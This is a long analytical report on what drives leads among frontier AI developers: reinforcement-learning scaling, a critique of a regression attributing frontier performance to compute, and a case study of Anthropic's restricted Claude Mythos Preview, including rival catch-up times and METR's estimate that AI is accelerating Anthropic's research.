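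xAI reached that scale in July 2025. It said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* adds that the company ran this stage "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's whole training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of that went on reinforcement learning, xAI used more than 1,000 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, whose results DeepSeek had published less than six months earlier.

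At this scale, choosing the wrong recipe is expensive. Khatri and colleagues found that a model's success rate on test problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain in success rate = (ceiling − starting rate) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*s*)

*M* is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *s* sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose two recipes start from zero with *s* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and an *M* of 1,000 chip-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 61% and an *M* of 4,000. After 2,000 chip-hours, the first reaches 33% and the second 20%. After 100,000, the first reaches 50% and the second 59%. The second overtakes the first at about 13,000 chip-hours, so a developer that could run only smaller tests might choose the wrong recipe.

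Khatri and colleagues also showed how to reduce this risk. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. A developer with a stable recipe can therefore learn a good deal about a large run before paying for all of it.

Reinforcement learning probably also works better on larger models, though nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain across scales. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling with a larger model. More pretraining also helped at Cursor, which makes programming tools. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's pretraining loss improved its results after reinforcement learning.

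A company can get some of this benefit without pretraining a model from scratch. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and spent its own compute on further training. According to the digital agency Digital Applied, Cursor had increased reinforcement learning 20-fold for the previous version, Composer 1.5, and had used more compute after pretraining than the base model's developer had used to pretrain it. The leading laboratories were scaling up too. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that major gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

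These gains may become too expensive to continue. Using OpenAI's published results, Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times as much computation when answering. A company that started at $1 million would have to spend $10 billion. If Ord is right, a rival could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in reinforcement learning by letting its model do about three times as much work per question, though it would pay for that extra work every time someone used the model. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data are limited and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3.

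Chinese developers matched o1-mini in about four months but took seven to nine months to match o1, o3 and GPT-5. This roughly fits the idea that leads in reinforcement learning had come to depend mainly on scale. However, the delay did not keep growing after o3, and part of the increase could also be due to the better base models and data behind OpenAI's later releases.

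## How much of the frontier compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much compute and methods contribute in general, which individual cases such as GPT-4 and o1 can't show. It concludes that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, while methods matter much more for smaller models. The paper uses "secret sauce" to mean whatever lets one developer get better results than others from the same compute.

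### The sample and the regression

Most of the models are open-weight ones from a leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Many share a base model, since 770 of the leaderboard's models build on only 211 base models. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten developers that the paper classes as major.

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. They calculated each model's training compute, *C*, as six operations per parameter per token. Then they fitted this equation, where *y* is the score as a fraction:

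ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀ *C* + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for a score of 90%, and it has no upper limit, so it suits a straight-line relation with the logarithm of compute. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- The number 0.789 is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
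- The period effect is what developers in general have gained since the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. The later periods run from October 2023 to June 2024 and from July 2024 to March 2025.
- The developer effect, or secret sauce, is how much better a developer's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period.
- The model effect is whatever remains, including specialised training, luck and errors in the data.

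Across all 809 models, differences in compute account for 32% of the variation in performance. Model effects account for 47%, more than any other term.

### Turning an effect into compute

Because ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, any other effect converts into an equivalent increase in compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

A developer effect of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 10^0.634, or 4.3, so a developer with that effect does as well as a small developer using 4.3 times as much compute. The last period's effect of 0.692 corresponds to a factor of 7.5 for shared progress.

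The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19 months apart, so shared methods improved roughly 3.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold, but their figure also includes gains that only some developers made. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists four other estimates. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth counts only gains that don't depend on scale and is below 1.1-fold.

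The developer effects convert as follows. The ranges come from the published standard errors and treat 0.789 as exact.

| Developer | Effect | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
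| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The estimates are least precise for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI could be anywhere from a fifth to 550 times as efficient as a small developer, so the data don't show whether it has proprietary methods that make it more efficient.

Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest factors, but neither has led the frontier. Nvidia made one of its models in the sample, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a larger model and distilling it. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes the developer look more efficient, as it does in other efficiency estimates. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as a possible ingredient of secret sauce. A company that trained on a rival's outputs could therefore appear to have a valuable technique of its own.

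The formula also overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute. It gives 10^25.8 FLOP, the figure you get by counting all the model's parameters instead of only those used for each token. That is about 18 times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP calculated earlier, so DeepSeek's real efficiency is probably well above 2.3.

Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. After adjusting for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of that spread comes from fine-tuning for different purposes and from errors in the compute figures, so training is less unpredictable than the spread suggests.

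A single compute factor also assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, which was not true of the methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the gain from compute vary over time. The gain rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are too noisy to rule out a rise of that size, which would matter a good deal if it were real.

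### Why small models give a different answer

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain two changes. The first is the improvement from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The second is the drop in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table shows what each term added to the log-odds.

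| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributes the same 0.7 in both columns. The answers differ because compute rose 5,000-fold between the two best models, which makes a 7.5-fold gain from methods look minor. The second comparison holds the score nearly constant while compute falls 50-fold, so better methods have to offset the entire reduction. With small developers included, the fall is about 8,000-fold.

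The two results are therefore compatible. But the claim about the frontier depends on compute having grown roughly 5,000-fold, and that number is doubtful.

### Checking the frontier result

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the authors' own research group, reports that 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance is "explained by scale alone." The underlying shares are 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if compute's contribution is measured from a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/300,000 of what GPT-3 used. With GPT-3's compute as the baseline, the shares would be 19% and 76%.

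These percentages thus describe the gap between a frontier model and a tiny one, whereas a capability lead is the gap between a frontier model and its closest rival. If two companies use the same compute and one has the better model, compute explains none of the gap between their models, even if it explains most of each model's score.

The changes in the table avoid this problem because they don't depend on a starting point, but they are still only as accurate as the compute figures. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about 60 times the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models and 16 times the estimate from the size of OpenAI's cluster. Even if OpenAI had used the largest cluster and longest run in Epoch AI's ranges, with every chip at its full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would have been only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

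For closed models, the study uses estimates by Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst who is not the study's co-author. Thompson (2026) explains that a parameter count given as 2 trillion means anything from 1 to 3 trillion, or even 4. He estimates the number of training tokens from the parameter count, so an error that doubles the parameters can quadruple the compute. Some of his estimates have proved accurate, including one of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3, which Elon Musk later confirmed. But he also infers size partly from jumps in scores on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. To that extent the regression is circular, because it uses compute to predict scores that helped to determine the compute estimates.

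The comparison also starts too low. OpenAI released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 70B and trained it with about 25 times as much compute, so the best model in the sample's first period was well behind the frontier. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute rose about twelvefold on the cluster estimate. Even starting from Llama 2 70B, the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier models would have raised compute only about 13-fold. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

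Compute's share depends on the inputs. With the cluster estimate for GPT-4.5, compute adds 2.0 of the 2.5 points, still nearly four-fifths. But the gain from tenfold compute may be smaller for large models. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 0.467 points instead of 0.789 when they looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models. With both changes, compute adds about 1.2 points, slightly less than half. The 0.467 gain is uncertain because it comes from 61 models and random errors in the compute figures would push it down.

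The paper repeats its analysis without the 16 models whose figures relied on Thompson's estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute contributes 1.5 points. The paper's table gives a total improvement of 2.5, but the scores of the two models compared, 30.2% and 73.2%, imply 1.8, so compute would explain about four-fifths of it. However, the compute figure for V3 includes parameters that are not used on a given token. Correcting for this at the same slope reduces compute's contribution to 0.5 points, or about a quarter of the improvement.

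A full correction would need a new regression, since other models in the sample may have the same problem and the slope would change. V3 is also unusually efficient. Compute clearly contributed to progress at the frontier, but a share of 80% to 90% is too precise and probably too high.

### The missing reasoning models

GPT-4.5 is the last leader in the sample only because the sample excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, for lack of data on the computation they use when answering. According to a footnote, including them makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although compute remains the largest factor. The main result therefore omits the clearest method lead of the period.

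The compute formula would also have missed most of the reinforcement learning in those models, since it counts only pretraining and fine-tuning tokens. The omission is small for OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI assumed that their reasoning training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base model. An extra 30% raises the log-odds by 0.09, while a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, the central estimate for reasoning training, raises them by 0.79. The regression would have attributed nearly all of that gain to OpenAI or to the individual model. The omission would matter much more for Grok 4, which xAI trained with far more reinforcement learning.

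Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems, using 785 models:

| Result | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from shared progress | 7.5-fold | 11-fold |
| Spread between models of one developer | 41-fold | 186-fold |
| Compute's share, best model of first period | 77% | 75% |
| Compute's share, best model of last period | 88% | 73% |

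Methods mattered more in mathematics, where compute's share at the frontier fell slightly instead of rising. The paper suggests that some developers targeted mathematical skills. Better training could evidently produce large gains in mathematics even without the long reasoning of o1, which fits the uneven benefits of reasoning training described earlier. Results from a general knowledge test may therefore not hold for the subjects where better methods have produced the largest leads.

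### What the regression can show about copying

Mertens and colleagues did not trace any method from one company to another. If a company invents a technique and most of its rivals adopt it within the same period, the regression counts much of the gain as shared progress. If the rivals never adopt it, the gain appears in the developer effect. The periods last nine to twelve months, which is too long to measure copying that takes weeks. Including reasoning models would not have solved this, because o1-preview and its first rivals all came out within the last period.

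Suppose OpenAI found a method worth ten times the compute at the start of a nine-month period, and every rival adopted it after four months. If all the companies released models at a steady rate, OpenAI's average advantage during that period would be four-ninths of 0.79, or 0.35. But the regression estimates one effect per company for the whole sample. Averaged over three periods, the advantage would be about 0.12, equivalent to only 1.4 times the compute, so a large but brief lead would barely show up in that estimate.

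The timing of shared progress is also odd. Its effect is 0.702 in the second period and 0.692 in the third, so the regression shows no general improvement in methods after mid-2024. But the regression excludes the reasoning models in which the most important new method of those months appeared.

They nevertheless infer from the differences between developers that technology may spread "slower than often assumed." The argument has some force, because if every company learned every useful technique within months, developer effects as large as Microsoft's should not appear in an average over two and a half years. However, the effects are clearest for companies that made efficient small models, and distillation and unusual training data could explain those effects. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show any advantage.

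Evidence from models trained with less compute suggests that followers improve quickly. In its simplest analysis, MIRI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The 50-fold fall in the secret sauce data took at most 26 months, a rate of at least sixfold a year. The 8,000-fold fall that includes small developers was at least 60-fold a year. These rates don't prove copying either, since independent research or distillation could also produce them.

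Some methods can spread between companies faster than others. Reasoning training spread within months, but a less visible technique, such as a way of selecting training data, could give a company a modest advantage for years.

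## Claude Mythos Preview, a lead of undisclosed origin

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not release the model to the public. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Anthropic has not explained how it made the model, so the case shows how well outsiders can tell whether a lead came from a larger training run or a new method when the developer keeps the details secret.

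### How large the jump was

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the scores can't be compared directly with public ones. In its report on the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic drew a straight line through its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at that pace.

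Anthropic also divided the slope of its recent progress by the slope of its earlier progress. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began. If it begins at Opus 4.6, the recent slope is calculated from two models announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, that slope would have been a third lower. The score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model precisely.

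The jump is measured against Anthropic's own earlier models, which had trailed OpenAI's on the public index. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and found Mythos Preview only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's best model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the conversion meant much, and few tests connect the two scales. If Naam is right, most of the jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

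Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some sceptics saw no large jump. *How good is Mythos?* points to CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, and to a Microsoft benchmark where Mythos Preview was almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI thinks CyberGym had become too easy a test to distinguish the two models. It also found that Microsoft had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received in April.

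Harder tests of the April version provide evidence of a real gap. The UK AI Security Institute asks models to break into simulated computer networks. Mythos Preview completed one of these, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. On CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, compared with 16.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released seven weeks later.

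These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them is weaker. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

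### What caused it

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that earlier Claude models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic says this is the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details are sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information.

This explanation doesn't establish whether the lead came from scale or from a method. Anthropic gave it to address whether AI had begun to speed up its research, and working out how to train a larger model also takes human research. The system card gives neither the number of parameters nor the training compute.

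Outside analysts mostly infer that Anthropic trained a larger model. Leaked material described a new tier above Opus, and Anthropic initially charged $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of Opus. Some analysts guess that the model has 10 trillion parameters, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Price is a poor guide to size because it also depends on the chips, the profit margin and how many parameters the model uses for each token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company now charges $8 per million input tokens for a newer and more capable model in the same class.

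A larger run could account for the whole jump. By Ho and colleagues' estimate from the Llama models, ten times as much compute adds roughly nine points on the public index. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same, gaining 5.8 points takes

10^(5.8 / 9) = 4.4

times as much compute as the trend would have provided. The Llama results vary enough for the true factor to be anywhere from 3.5 to 8. Such a run need not have been unusual for the industry. One outside guess of 10²⁷ FLOP would be close to the general trend for frontier models, even if it was a large step for Anthropic.

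Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public on 16 April and conceded that it trailed Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was only one point above Anthropic's old trend, which is within the margin of error. If Anthropic had found a method that improved models of every size and used it in Opus 4.7, that model should have been well above the trend too. Mythos Preview's lead is therefore more likely to have come from a larger run or a method that works best at large scale. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic may have pretrained Opus 4.7 before it discovered a method that works at every size.

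Three pieces of evidence would separate the explanations:

| Evidence | Larger run alone | New method that works at any size | New method that needs scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for Mythos Preview, compared with Opus 4.6 | Much more | Similar | Much more |
| Result of using Mythos Preview's recipe on an Opus-sized model | Little or no gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| Result of using Opus 4.6's recipe in a run as large as Mythos Preview's | As good as Mythos Preview | Clearly worse | Clearly worse |

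Anthropic could answer the first point from its records, and it may already have run experiments like the other two. It has reasons not to publish this information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals, but the assessment covers its research in general and doesn't tie any secret to Mythos Preview.

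### When rivals caught up

Few outsiders could test Mythos Preview, so the dates on which rivals matched it are mostly inferred. For general capability, the best stand-in is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Anthropic says it developed the Fable models to make Mythos-level capabilities widely available, with safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses. On the public index, Fable 5 scored within about a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already available. OpenAI had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview's general level by mid-June, ten weeks after the announcement, and possibly much earlier.

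Google and Moonshot had probably passed Claude Mythos Preview by 23 October, because their models scored at least as high as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's model at 55 and both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 at 53. Earlier models from either company may have matched Mythos Preview sooner.

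On Epoch AI's cybersecurity trend, a developer exactly on the trend would reach Mythos Preview's level in seven months, by early November. One that stayed three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would reach it in four months, by early August. In Anthropic's comparison from November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61% on CyScenarioBench, more than twice Mythos Preview's 29.2%. Anthropic warns that each company's scores come from different tasks, though Epoch AI had confirmed with the test's developer that earlier scores were comparable. Even with that doubt, OpenAI had very probably caught up by November.

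| Rival | General capability | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By mid-June 2026 (at most 10 weeks) | Probably by November 2026 (at most 7 months) |
| Google | By 23 October 2026 (at most 28 weeks) | No comparable score for Gemini 4 |
| Moonshot AI | By 23 October 2026 (at most 28 weeks) | No comparable score |

A large training run takes months, so OpenAI's general lag is too short for it to have copied Anthropic from scratch. OpenAI must have begun most of the work on GPT-5.5 Pro before it could learn anything from the announcement. The restricted release also made it hard for OpenAI and others to train on Mythos Preview's outputs. Moonshot had more opportunity to train on Fable 5's outputs, since that model was public for months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

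The restriction also makes the lead hard to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic had no general lead in public releases that spring, because OpenAI's models were at the top of the index. Counting internal use would start Anthropic's lead before the announcement, since its staff had an early version from 24 February. That would add six weeks to every lag in the table, but the early version was weaker and OpenAI may have had unreleased models too.

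### Could a lead feed itself?

A developer that keeps its best model to itself can still use it for research. If the model speeds up that research, the developer may reach the next level of capability sooner and extend its lead.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its models let it progress 1.7 times as fast as its rival. After a year, the rival would need 3 + 0.7 × 12 = 11.4 months to reach the leader's level at its current pace. But the rival may get the same speed-up once its own models are as good as the ones that accelerated the leader. It would then follow the same path three months later, so the lag would stay at three months even as the gap in capability grew. For the lag to grow, the leader must gain something the rival won't get later, such as more compute to run its models and test their ideas. Releasing the model further reduces how much the speed-up extends the lead,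 because rivals can then use the model in their own research.

#### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. According to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, the survey was an informal Slack poll with 130 responses from volunteers. They picked from a list of options, and the question included an example that might have influenced them. Anthropic cautioned against treating such quick reactions as reliable figures.

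METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Opus 4.6, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also noted previous research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A separate survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview had more modest results. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

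Even a true fourfold gain in productivity would not make progress four times as fast, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain its staff reported. Greenblatt thought that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by about 1.75 times. The disagreement is about how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If

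speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)^*e*

then Anthropic's figures imply an *e* of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 ≈ 2, and Greenblatt's imply about 0.40. With Anthropic's value, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 1.3 times.

Opus 4.7's return to the old trend is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was not helping much. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 seven weeks after its staff got the early version of Mythos Preview, which left little time for any help to show.

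#### The estimates of November 2026

METR later spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025.

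The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. This matches a simple check, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even the group's most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

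Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their estimates vary by method. Extrapolating staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusions.

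#### Objections

METR's measurement of faster progress includes the jump at Mythos Preview, which may have been a one-off gain from training a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step followed by progress at the old pace, but argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. METR's newer trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Removing the 5.8-point jump from a year's gain leaves about 23 points, or 1.5 times the earlier rate. A one-off jump would explain a large part of the acceleration but not all of it.

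The estimate also depends on whose models METR counts. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

The share due to AI is the hardest figure to check, because it rests on judgement and on evidence that Anthropic removed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, offers a partial check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasons that better methods are only one source of progress,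 so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as research accelerates. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is consistent with her estimate, but these reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

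Public releases up to October don't show Anthropic's lead growing during 2026, as it should have if AI had nearly doubled the company's pace while its rivals' pace stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the public index in September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index a month later. In Anthropic's November comparison, its Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on every test with results for both, but OpenAI's model was about two months older. Rivals may have been getting similar help from their own models, or Anthropic may have made its fastest progress in models it had not yet released.
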